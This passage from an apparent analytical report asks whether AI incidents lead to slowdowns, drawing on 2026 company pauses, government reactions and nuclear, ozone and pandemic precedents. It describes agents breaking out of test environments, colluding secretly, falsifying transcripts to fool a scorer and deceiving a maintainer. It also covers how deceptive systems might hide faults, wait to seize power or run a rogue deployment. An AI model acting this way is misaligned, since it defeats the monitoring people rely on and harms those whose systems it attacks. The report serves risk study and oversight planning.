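One drawback of these pauses is that each company set its own conditions for restarting and judged for itself when it had met them. After the first pause, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means giving companies "enough time" to reach reasonable safety standards rather than fixing a delay in advance, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". The two views are compatible, because a pause can end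 when a company meets a standard that outsiders set and verify.

### How governments reacted

Governments talked about the incidents more than they restricted AI in response. The AI Kill Switch Act was before the US Congress from July 23, but at the end of November Amodei was still outlining what federal legislation might contain. In September, OpenAI called for a federal framework and acknowledged that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks. Lotz writes that states have led AI regulation so far, that calls for new restrictions are growing, and that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift.

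President Trump's position changed less than the companies' did. Despite the September agreement with President Xi, he believes fears about AI are overblown, according to Condon. He told reporters that people who wanted the United States to slow down were trying to stop its progress because it was ahead of China.

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence came on September 29, a few days after those remarks. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. A voluntary accord can help companies act together, but it leaves them free to return to their earlier pace.

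After the September summit, the United States and China created a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other. The hotline doesn't slow AI development, but it could help the two governments agree on what has happened if a more serious incident occurs. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November. Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay under human control.

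The European Union may be the first to use its legal powers in response to the incidents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission has been able since August 2 to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its developer. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, and the incidents happened during tests. The planned investigations don't yet amount to a slowdown.

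American voters would probably support a slowdown. In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Polls taken after the incidents can't show by themselves whether the incidents changed anyone's mind, since many respondents may already have been worried. But these polls suggest that US public opinion is a smaller obstacle to a slowdown than officeholders are.

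### How much the slowdowns cost in time

A slowdown makes AI progress slower than it would otherwise have been, so progress can still speed up during one. Faster progress in late 2026 therefore doesn't prove that the pauses had no effect, but it suggests that their effect was small compared with whatever was driving AI forward.

A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the slowdown. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. If a company improving at that rate makes no progress for six weeks and then resumes at the same rate, the tasks its models can handle at any later date will be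 about 23% shorter than they otherwise would have been. OpenAI's two pauses totaled about 25 days, which gives about 15% by the same method.

The real losses were probably smaller. OpenAI kept smaller training runs and other research going during its first pause, and Anthropic paused only some of its reinforcement learning. During the November delay, Anthropic could keep improving models it had already pretrained. But the calculation leaves out the largest run that OpenAI put on hold, and a company could lose more than six weeks if a delayed start caused other delays.

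The new safeguards could slow the companies for longer than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored model activity, an expense that continues after training restarts. It also says the security work brought great cost and delays to frontier research. By comparison, experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is little for a company of its size.

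Amodei's estimate of how much extra time would be useful is much longer than six weeks. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to advance alignment.

No coordinated halt followed the incidents either. By early September, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading companies to have revealed pauses in training, and both had seen their own models misbehave. This suggests that the Hugging Face break-in did not alarm companies without an incident of their own enough to make them stop work.

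### Did the incidents cause the pauses?

The timing suggests that the incidents slowed development. OpenAI stopped some work immediately after the break-in, Anthropic's first pause followed its own incidents, and OpenAI paused again within days when another agent got online. But other pressures were also building in the summer of 2026, so the timing alone doesn't show that the incidents caused the pauses.

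The companies' choice of which activities to stop is better evidence that the incidents caused the pauses. OpenAI first stopped research jobs in which models could execute code or reach the internet, the kind of work that had just gone wrong. Anthropic, whose incidents had happened during cybersecurity tests, paused such tests of unreleased models. In September, OpenAI made the restart depend on fixing the gap that the agent had found. A company slowing down to please investors, or out of general concern about fast progress, would have had no particular reason to start with these activities.

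Faster progress still explains part of what happened. Amodei put it ahead of the break-in, and one of the two reasons OpenAI gave in August was Astra's hacking ability, which it had found in testing. OpenAI would probably have slowed Astra's release even without the Hugging Face break-in. In April, Anthropic had held back Mythos for a similar reason.

The 2026 pauses were caused partly by the models' capabilities and partly by their misbehavior. If companies would slow down at a given level of capability however well their models behaved, the slowdown is weak evidence that the world is a dangerous one, because AI can become more capable in safe worlds too. Misbehavior by the models is stronger evidence, though not proof. The link between slowdowns and danger is therefore probably weaker than it would be if companies slowed down only after incidents.

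The companies may also have had financial motives for pausing. OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and in June critics called Anthropic's pause proposal cover for its stock listing. A company about to sell shares has reason to look responsible, especially after its models have hacked other businesses, but it also has reason to keep its products ahead. Nolan describes the two companies as competing to appear the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave. That could explain why the pauses were public and short. It explains less convincingly why the companies paused at all, since both could have announced new safeguards while continuing to train.

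A pause may also have helped OpenAI keep worried researchers from leaving. Axios reported that its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and other senior people who had worked on safety had recently left. Over a thousand employees across the industry had just signed a letter about slowing down. If so, the incidents also contributed to the pause by making employees more alarmed and harder for their employers to ignore.

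The November delay is the hardest case to interpret. If Amodei's account is accurate, the delay is evidence against the simple story that companies slow down only after incidents. But the summer's incidents may have influenced the decision indirectly. Two months earlier, Amodei had told every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. Anthropic then required a higher standard of alignment and security before it would train its next model, and the incidents probably had some effect on where it set that standard.

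Outsiders also can't tell from a public essay how much the delay changed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the delay on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another reader wrote that the company was making other sacrifices, including moving researchers to safety work. That reader also guessed that Anthropic had become less worried about Chinese companies catching up, which would make a delay less risky for it.

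Even on a favorable reading, the pauses of 2026 support only part of the case for preparing research in advance. They suggest that a company whose models cause an alarming incident is quite likely to stop the related work for a few weeks. That is long enough to repair a training environment or extend monitoring, especially if engineers have already designed the improvements. An alignment project that needs two years without new frontier models would have gained almost nothing from any of the four slowdowns.

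## When have accidents in other fields led to lasting restrictions?

The companies' pauses in 2026 mostly lasted a few weeks. A slowdown of several years would probably need binding rules that outlast public attention. Accidents in other fields have sometimes led to binding international rules within months, but in the best-known example the rules covered warnings and emergency aid and did not limit the dangerous activity itself.

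### Why some disasters change policy

Political scientists use the term focusing event for something that suddenly draws attention to a problem. John Kingdon coined it in 1984, and Thomas Birkland defined it more precisely in 1997. As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster*, Birkland's focusing events are sudden and fairly rare, and they do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm. The harm is concentrated in a particular place or community, and officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time.

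Birkland called these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract. Many disasters change nothing. School shootings in the United States attract much attention but seldom lead to new policy, partly because rival groups promote competing accounts of the problem. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, by contrast, ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

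DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that policy windows tend to open after people have experienced the same problem several times, and rarely after a single event. If AI policy works this way, the series of incidents in 2026 may matter more than the Hugging Face break-in alone.

Laws passed after a disaster don't necessarily address its causes. Between March and August 2020, the US Congress passed eleven laws in response to COVID-19, including a $2 trillion relief package. DeLeo and colleagues found that none of them changed existing policies or institutions to prevent a similar crisis.

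According to another theory, punctuated equilibrium, policy stays much the same for long periods and then changes a lot in short bursts. Disasters, court rulings and political upheavals can all start a burst. If the theory is right, years of little AI regulation are weak evidence about what governments would do after a shock. It also suggests that rules written in a hurry can last a long time, even if they are bad.

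### Five conditions for an international agreement

The Option Space, a newsletter that covers AI geopolitics, published a study of when warning shots lead to international agreements. It examined Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, with brief comparisons to other crises. The study selected well-documented, distinct events that people often mention in debates about AI governance and that were followed by different amounts of international cooperation. It also described domestic reforms and voluntary schemes, but counted only international agreements as successes.

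It concluded that an agreement is more likely under five conditions:

- Existing institutions: a body with technical expertise and diplomatic standing can bring governments together and draft a treaty quickly.
- Clear attribution: the evidence of what caused the harm is unambiguous.
- Harm across borders: the event directly damages several countries.
- Aligned political interests: governments have enough reason to cooperate despite their rivalries.
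- Available solutions: experts have already worked out technical or policy responses.

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, reached similar conclusions from the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19. It adds that somebody must have the authority to act fast, and that others must see this authority as legitimate. It also thinks lasting rules are more likely when a crisis hurts all the major powers about equally, because none can treat it as a rival's problem.

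The 2008 financial crisis came closest to producing lasting restrictions. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had the necessary expertise and powers. The reforms included stricter international capital requirements and a scoring system for the world's most important banks. A bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. Regulators can therefore tighten the limits on a growing bank without waiting for another crisis.

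WannaCry has more in common with the AI incidents of 2026. The malicious software infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and Britain afterward centralized its response to cyberattacks. Few international rules followed, despite the harm in many countries. Chatham House attributes this to the lack of an institution with jurisdiction or a prepared way to respond.

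### Three Mile Island: national reform and no treaty

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down after its cooling system malfunctioned. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days before the meltdown.

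The United States already had a Nuclear Regulatory Commission when the Three Mile Island accident happened, so it could tighten its rules without creating a new authority. After a presidential commission reported on the accident, the regulator reformed operator training and emergency planning. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance.

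According to The Option Space, the reforms improved safety but also raised costs. Utilities canceled many planned reactors between 1980 and 1984, and the regulator approved no new ones until 2012. Of the four cases, this one came closest to a long slowdown of an entire technology. But the accident was only part of the cause. Utilities had been canceling reactors since the mid-1970s, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected.

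The UN-affiliated International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed its safety standards after the accident but kept them voluntary. In 1982, it began sending safety reviewers to countries that asked for them. Governments still had no general duty to warn their neighbors about a release of radiation.

### Chernobyl: a fast agreement on warnings and aid

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government waited nearly three days to disclose the accident. By then, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation.

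On May 21, 1986, the IAEA's board made the decision that led to two new treaties. The agency adopted both on September 26, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. One requires countries to give notice of nuclear accidents, and the other sets out how they can request and provide emergency help. The United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed immediately, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). The notification treaty took effect a month later and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

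The IAEA could move this fast partly because in 1984 it had published guidelines on reporting accidents, which the Soviet Union had helped write. The negotiators based the notification treaty on them. The agency also had guidelines on emergency assistance. When a reporter asked what the treaty would have changed in April, the agency's head, Hans Blix, said "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

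Governments also agreed quickly because they left out the most contentious proposals. A country has to report an accident only if the contamination is likely to cross a border and affect another country's safety, and it can insist that other governments keep the details confidential. The Netherlands wanted countries to report any accident that required an emergency response outside the plant. The conference referred this and other stronger proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion.

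Neither treaty limits how countries build or run reactors, and Blix said that the agency's members had "no mood of dismantling nuclear power". A treaty on reactor safety came in 1994, eight years after the accident. It requires countries to submit national reports for other members to review every three years, as Liou explains in *International Legal Instruments Corroborate Liability, Safety Regimes*. A treaty to increase compensation for nuclear damage followed in 1997 but did not take effect until 2015. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, some governments tried and failed to strengthen the safety treaty, and settled for a political declaration.

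### The ozone layer: a real restriction, but perhaps not because of an incident

In May 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Formal treaty negotiations began in December 1986, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the report, on September 16, 1987. The protocol took effect at the start of 1989. Unlike the Chernobyl treaties, it restricted the source of the danger. Countries agreed to cut their use of CFCs, chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, by about half.

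The Option Space treats the ozone hole as a warning shot that came when the solutions were ready. Two chemists had described the danger in 1974, and the United Nations Environment Programme had built a framework for negotiations. The chemical company DuPont had developed profitable alternatives to CFCs, which gave it a reason to stop opposing regulation.

Benedick (2005), the chief US negotiator, gave a different account in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*. He told the US Senate that during the negotiations most scientists regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly that did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. He described the protocol as preventive action against a future danger, not a response to a harmful event. Scientists did not establish beyond dispute that CFCs were responsible until March 1988, six months after governments had adopted the treaty.

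If Benedick is right, governments can restrict a valuable product before they are sure what is causing the harm. News of the ozone hole may still have increased public support for a treaty, but the Montreal Protocol is at least as good an example of governments acting on a scientific forecast as of governments responding to a warning shot.

Agreement within the US government was also uncertain. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2024) show that several departments tried to weaken the US position in 1987. That May, President Reagan's economic advisers estimated that the benefits of freezing CFC use and then cutting it by 20% were about 100 times the costs. In June, Reagan sided with the supporters of a strong treaty. The State Department also expected that, without a treaty, US courts would use an existing domestic law to force the government to restrict CFCs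 at home, which would hurt American companies. This gave even opponents of regulation a reason to want an international agreement.

The cuts agreed in 1987 were too small for the ozone layer to recover, but the protocol required governments to review them regularly in light of new evidence. Talbot's *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* describes how findings published after the signing led to calls for stricter limits and a meeting in June 1990. Over time, governments expanded the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90.

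### COVID-19: enormous harm and a slow treaty

The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency in January 2020. Its members agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021 and adopted it on May 20, 2025, more than five years after the declaration.

The treaty is still incomplete because governments have not agreed on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. Countries can't sign the treaty until they do. In September 2026, one of the treaty's architects warned about delays (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). Two months later, governments said they would finish the annex by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

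Here too, governments could build on the WHO and a set of international health regulations, which they had revised in 2005 after the SARS outbreak. But they disagreed about where the virus came from, and rich countries bought most of the early vaccines for themselves. The treaty gives the WHO no direct power to enforce it, and the United States has not joined.

More harm did not lead to faster rules in these four cases. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, but the treaty that followed took the longest. The table gives the time from each event to the first major new agreement or institution.

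| Event | First major result | Time taken | What existed beforehand | What remained unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Industry inspection body in the United States | 9 months | A national regulator | International standards stayed voluntary |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Treaties on notification and emergency aid | 5 months | The IAEA and its published guidelines | Binding safety standards, compensation |
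| Ozone hole report, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 28 months | A UN framework, a decade of research, substitutes for CFCs | Cuts too small until governments tightened them |
| COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | 64 months | The WHO and its health regulations | Sharing of pathogens and vaccines, enforcement |

### How much the cases can prove

Four cases are too few to show which of the five conditions matter. If each condition is present or absent, there are 32 combinations, and four cases can cover at most four.

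Chernobyl and Fukushima both received the highest international severity rating, and the IAEA existed both times, but only Chernobyl led quickly to binding treaties. One possible reason is that Chernobyl did more damage in other countries, which would support the condition about harm across borders. Another is that by 2011 governments had already adopted the rules that were easiest to agree on.

Choosing famous cases also makes accidents look more influential than they are. Suppose that 10 out of 100 serious accidents lead to a lasting international rule. People remember 8 of those 10, partly because of the rule, but only 9 of the other 90. A researcher who studies the 17 famous accidents will find that 47% led to a rule, although the true rate is 10%. These numbers are invented, but the bias is probably real. The Option Space reduced this bias by including events that led to little cooperation.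 But these events were still well-known disasters, and the study left out the many near misses that few people heard about.

Another problem is that political interests look more aligned once a treaty exists. In early June 1987, Reagan's cabinet was divided and he had not made up his mind. If he had chosen differently, historians might now cite the ozone negotiations as an example of what happens when interests conflict. The study acknowledges some of these limits and describes the conditions as a "rough map" rather than a way to predict outcomes.

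### The July 2026 break-in

Scoring an incident before anyone knows its full consequences avoids some of the hindsight problem. The Hugging Face break-in fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event fairly well because it was sudden, affected one identifiable company, and revealed a larger danger. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, writes that the immediate consequences were limited but could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid. The break-in fits the five conditions for an international agreement less well.

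| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existing institutions | Partly | Some countries have AI safety institutes, but no international body has the expertise and standing that the IAEA had in 1986 |
| Clear attribution | Mostly | OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible |
| Harm across borders | No | The direct damage was limited and fell mainly on one company |
| Aligned political interests | No | Several company heads supported pacing, but President Trump rejected a slowdown |
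| Available solutions | Partly | OpenAI could secure its test environments, and a US bill appeared within two days, but governments had no agreed draft treaty |

The score for attribution depends heavily on OpenAI's honesty. Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible for the attack when it reported it to the police. It announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role five days later. The victim of an AI attack may find traces of it, but these don't necessarily identify the model or its developer. If OpenAI had kept quiet, governments might have spent months arguing about the cause, as they did with COVID-19.

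The study would predict no quick treaty from such a low score, and governments had not agreed on one by early December. That was four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, almost as long as the IAEA took to adopt its two treaties in 1986. But this is weak support for the five conditions, since most incidents don't lead to a treaty.

The measures governments did adopt more closely resemble the earlier cases. The US–China hotline for AI incidents, like the notification treaty after Chernobyl, helps governments share information but doesn't limit the technology. Governments can often agree on this kind of measure first because they give up little by adopting it.

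Three Mile Island resembles the break-in more than the other three historical cases do. Both did little direct harm and exposed failures that companies and a national government could correct by themselves. After Three Mile Island, the US nuclear industry created an inspection body, which became the model for an international one after Chernobyl. AI companies could likewise set up outside inspections now, and governments could extend them to other countries after a more serious incident.

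The kind of harm may matter as much as the amount. By Chatham House's reasoning, an AI failure that disrupted banks in the United States, Europe and China at once would be more likely to lead to an agreement than a worse disaster in only one of those places.

Even then, an agreement to stop developing frontier AI would go further than anything that followed these accidents. The Montreal Protocol is the only one of the treaties that forced countries to give up much of a valuable product, and manufacturers had substitutes for it. Companies have no comparable substitute for more capable AI models. A 40% chance of a slowdown after a warning shot was used in the invented example earlier in this report. That may be reasonable for a short pause by one company, but the historical cases suggest that an international halt is much less likely.

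## Would the most dangerous systems give a warning at all?

A capable AI system, unlike a faulty reactor, might be able to hide its faults from the people who run it. If a system has aims its developers would reject, and can work out that they would retrain it or shut it down if they noticed, it has reason to behave well until it can achieve those aims. The most dangerous systems might therefore cause no warning incidents, in which case nobody would slow down when it mattered most.

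This objection challenges the assumption that warning shots are more common in dangerous worlds than in safe ones. Some people who raise it mean that developers should plan safety measures that work even if no warning comes, because a system smarter than its developers has a strong incentive not to give one. That rule can be sound even if warnings usually come.

### The older debate about early failures

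When GPT-3 was the best-known language model, AI safety researchers were already arguing about whether to expect warnings. They disagreed partly about how suddenly AI would improve. In a sudden jump, systems might go from being too weak to fool anyone to being able to seize power, with no time for failed attempts. Researchers who expected warnings thought progress would be gradual enough for weaker systems to misbehave clumsily first.

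Skeptics replied that gradual progress might not be enough to produce a warning, because AI systems could become good at deceiving people and judging whether a bid for power would succeed before they are able to seize it. Such systems wouldn't try until they were likely to succeed. The skeptics compared this to a mutiny. A crew's anger may grow slowly, but sensible sailors keep quiet until enough of them are ready to act, so the captain never sees a failed attempt.

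The researchers who expected warnings accepted that a failed takeover might never happen, but they thought lesser offenses would reveal the problem. People often get caught deceiving each other for small gains, and an AI system running a company might similarly embezzle money long before any system could take over a country. One researcher estimated a 90% chance of an incident comparable to a crime, a 60% chance of one that did a lot of damage and made huge news, and a 20% chance of a failed attempt to take over the world. These estimates assumed that progress would be gradual and that nobody would have solved the problem by the time AI systems could do each kind of damage.

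They also disagreed about how similar advanced AI systems would be to one another. A deceptive system that expects its developers to replace it soon might act early, even with a poor chance of success, and so give people a warning. If the replacement will have the same aims, though, the old system loses little by waiting. Similar systems could also wait and act together. The other side replied that developers would train systems for very different tasks, so the systems' aims would vary and one might expose another.

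*Will there be warning shots?* (August 2025) argues that a rogue superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people time to respond, so any clear disaster would almost have to come from a much weaker AI. It also doubts that warnings will grow in proportion to capability, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Around 2010, some people thought the world would take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. By 2025, models had done both in laboratory tests, and the response was roughly "a collective shrug". The essay predicted that slightly more determined escape attempts wouldn't make the news either.

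### What the incidents of 2026 add

80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls the widely reported Hugging Face break-in the first known case of a company losing control of its AI systems so badly that their actions would have been a serious felony for a person. The older estimates put the chance of such an incident at 90%, so the break-in fits what the researchers who expected warnings had predicted. METR had also documented dozens of smaller incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

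Some of the people most worried about AI also felt vindicated. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) described the findings as "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels than its author had thought possible. But the skeptics in the older debate had predicted more narrowly that systems deceiving people would give no early warning. The break-in is a weak test of this prediction because the agents mostly tried to deceive a program.

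*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had accidentally given most of the agents impossible tasks. The agents soon worked out how to generate the answers without solving the tasks, but they wrongly inferred that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, the records of what they had done, and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although early accounts said they did it to steal answers.

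At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. Whenever the agents explained this tampering in their written reasoning, it was aimed at the scorer, not a human reader.

A UK AI Security Institute test provides better evidence about AI deceiving people. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how an agent invented several identities to persuade a maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Its use of Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, first triggered the institute's security alert. The skeptics did not expect such clumsy deception to come to light, but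 we can't infer from this case how many better deceivers have gone uncaught.

The break-in supports the skeptics' view that similar systems would act together. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another shared a secret message board. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and no agent did. A developer therefore can't count on one AI system to report another, at least when the two are this similar.

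People can also keep an incident hidden. Moody describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on tasks. In May they impersonated its administrator, using a username that swapped one letter for a nearly identical Cyrillic one. The incident became public only in September, though OpenAI had apparently known about it for months. Fortune (2026) notes that no existing policy on frontier AI would have required OpenAI or Hugging Face to report the July break-in, even to a government. So the chance of a warning shot depends on what companies disclose as well as how AI systems behave.

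### Why so clear a warning may not come again

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher and one of the three investigators, thinks the break-in may be the clearest warning shot anyone ever gets. She explained in a September interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ajeya Cotra*) that the agents could carry out long, difficult projects but paid almost no attention to whether people might be watching.

Cotra doubts that this combination will last. The same models give relationship advice as chatbots, so they already understand people fairly well. They seem to have taken their idea of the scorer from a research paper about the test. If the paper had described human reviewers instead, Cotra thinks the agents would probably have tried just as hard to fool them.

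The break-in also came to light partly by luck. The agents attacked an outside company that, in Cotra's view, wasn't very important to their goal. Agents that quietly took over computers inside an AI company could do more damage without any outsider noticing. The investigators could also read the agents' reasoning because it was in English. If future systems reason in a form people can't read, investigators may have to ask another AI what happened, with no way to check its answer.

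Cotra (2026) first made the argument on August 28 in a blog post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which attracted attention for its timeline. She wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" from the reward hacking known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expected extremely rapid progress over the next six months and was not sure that another warning shot would come before it was too late. Readers could easily take this as a forecast of a takeover within six months.

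Cotra revised the post two days later. In the new version, which Platformer quotes, she predicted that within six months AI agents would probably be capable of a rogue deployment, meaning they could keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. To take over, the hidden agents would then have to recruit newer models, weaken the company's security and gain control as the company handed over more of its work to AI. She also narrowed her claim about warnings, and now doubted only that another one would be as clear. In the interview she added that the six-month estimate assumed no dramatic improvement in the companies' security.

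The six months end in late February 2027. Progress has been as fast as Cotra expected. In November, Cotra judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic already appeared to meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. But OpenAI has since moved its training offline and extended its monitoring, which might count as the security improvement her estimate left out. The forecast will be hard to check even in March, because it is about what agents could do and a successful rogue deployment would be secret.

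Something close to a rogue deployment may already have been possible in July. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) describes three successive groups of agents at OpenAI, the last of which took over part of the company's systems. OpenAI says that agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster between July 13 and 19, a period that the outside investigators did not examine. Patel thinks the public evidence doesn't rule out a lasting rogue deployment, although he doubts there was one. Again, the agents weren't trying to be quiet, and according to Cotra, their activity once they had this access was so conspicuous that it alerted OpenAI's security staff.

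Critics have mostly objected to how people describe the incidents, and less to Cotra's dates. Moody thinks calling AI agents "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism, though he finds it hard to describe their cooperation without human terms. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* complains of "breathless headlines". Haggstrom's *Going rogue* quotes the commentator Buckley, who said before Cotra's post that the models "didn't develop their own agenda". Buckley thinks people set the objective, relaxed the usual security controls and underestimated how effectively the model would pursue it.

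An AI system can still hide things without having an agenda of its own. The agents falsified records just to pass a test. But waiting months for a better opportunity requires an aim that lasts beyond the current task. If Buckley is right, systems like these agents have little reason to wait, so they will probably keep misbehaving early and giving people warnings.

The evidence on lasting aims is mixed. Most agents seemed to give high priority to finishing their own tasks within a fixed budget. But some risked failing those tasks to help the group. Agents running on July 19 also found an earlier group's messages and continued its work, so a group's project can outlast all the agents that started it.

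### Visible and hidden danger in the worked example

The earlier worked example gave every dangerous world the same chance of a warning shot. To represent concealment, we can split the 0.3 chance of danger into visible and hidden danger, each with a probability of 0.15. Visible danger produces a warning shot 80% of the time, and hidden danger produces one only 5% of the time. The other inputs stay the same, and these new ones are invented too.

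| | Visible danger | Hidden danger | Safe | All worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of worlds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| With a warning shot | 1,200 | 75 | 700 | 1,975 |
| Slowdown after a warning shot | 480 | 30 | 280 | 790 |
| Slowdown without a warning shot | 15 | 71 | 315 | 401 |
| All slowdowns | 495 | 101 | 595 | 1,191 |
| Share of worlds with a slowdown | 42% | 8.5% | 50% | 100% |
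| Share of worlds without a warning shot | 3.7% | 17.8% | 78.5% | 100% |

If a slowdown happens, the probability of visible danger rises from 0.15 to 0.42, and the probability of hidden danger falls from 0.15 to 0.085. Slowdowns are even less common in worlds with hidden danger (6.75%) than in safe worlds (8.5%), because safe worlds have more alarming incidents.

This means that research that needs a slowdown benefits from the link between danger and slowdowns only if it addresses visible danger. The multiplier is about 2.8 for such research, compared with 0.57 for research that needs a slowdown but addresses hidden danger. The two kinds of danger are equally likely at the start, but a slowdown is almost five times as likely when the danger is visible.

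A lack of incidents is only partly reassuring. Without a warning shot, the total chance of danger falls from 30% to 21.5%, but the chance of hidden danger rises from 15% to 17.8% and makes up more than four-fifths of the danger that remains. A government that took a year without incidents as proof of safety would be ignoring hidden danger, which a lack of incidents can't rule out.

These results depend heavily on the 5% figure. If many deceptive systems are as clumsy as the one in the UK test, so that hidden danger produces a warning shot 30% of the time rather than 5%, a slowdown would raise the probability of hidden danger to 17.6% instead of lowering it. The older debate about clumsy early failures is in effect about this number, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that it was above zero for that year's systems. Cotra argues that it will fall as systems pay more attention to people.

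### Looking for danger that has caused no incident

Researchers could look for hidden misalignment before it causes an accident, and a convincing discovery might have the same effect as a warning shot. Suppose a search finds the misalignment in half of the worlds where hidden danger has caused no incident, with no false alarms. If companies and governments respond to the discovery as they would to a warning shot, the chance of a slowdown in worlds with hidden danger rises from 6.75% to about 23%. If the discovery is only half as likely as a warning shot to bring a slowdown, the chance is about 14%. The lower figure may be closer to the truth, because laboratory findings had drawn little reaction by 2025.

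One way to search is to test the monitoring itself. METR has begun trying to get bad behavior past AI companies' monitoring systems, which gives an idea of what a capable model could get away with. This is useful even if the current model is harmless, because it shows how reassuring a lack of alerts should be.

Searching is just as important during a pause, because the repairs may hide a problem without solving it. Cotra describes how this could happen even if a company never deliberately rewards concealment. Suppose a monitor catches agents cheating during training, and the company deletes those attempts and continues. Any cheating the monitor missed stays in the training data and earns a reward, so the model learns to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't catch. Retiring a model that misbehaved and trying a slightly different training method can have a similar effect, since the new method may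 just fail to reveal the problem.

Some people have suggested a more direct route, in which future agents learn a dark lesson from OpenAI's decision to stop running one of the models involved in the break-in. *Future agents shouldn’t care about being undeployed for misbehavior* disputes this. Companies retire almost all their public models, after a median of about a year and a half, so being shut down isn't much of a special punishment. Cotra's concern about selection doesn't depend on what agents think of being shut down.

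In the worked example, the chance of visible danger after a slowdown is 42%. If repairs hide the problem instead of fixing it in one-fifth of those cases, the chance of hidden danger rises from 8.5% to about 17%, which is higher than before the slowdown. Incidents would also become rarer, so the repairs would appear to have worked.

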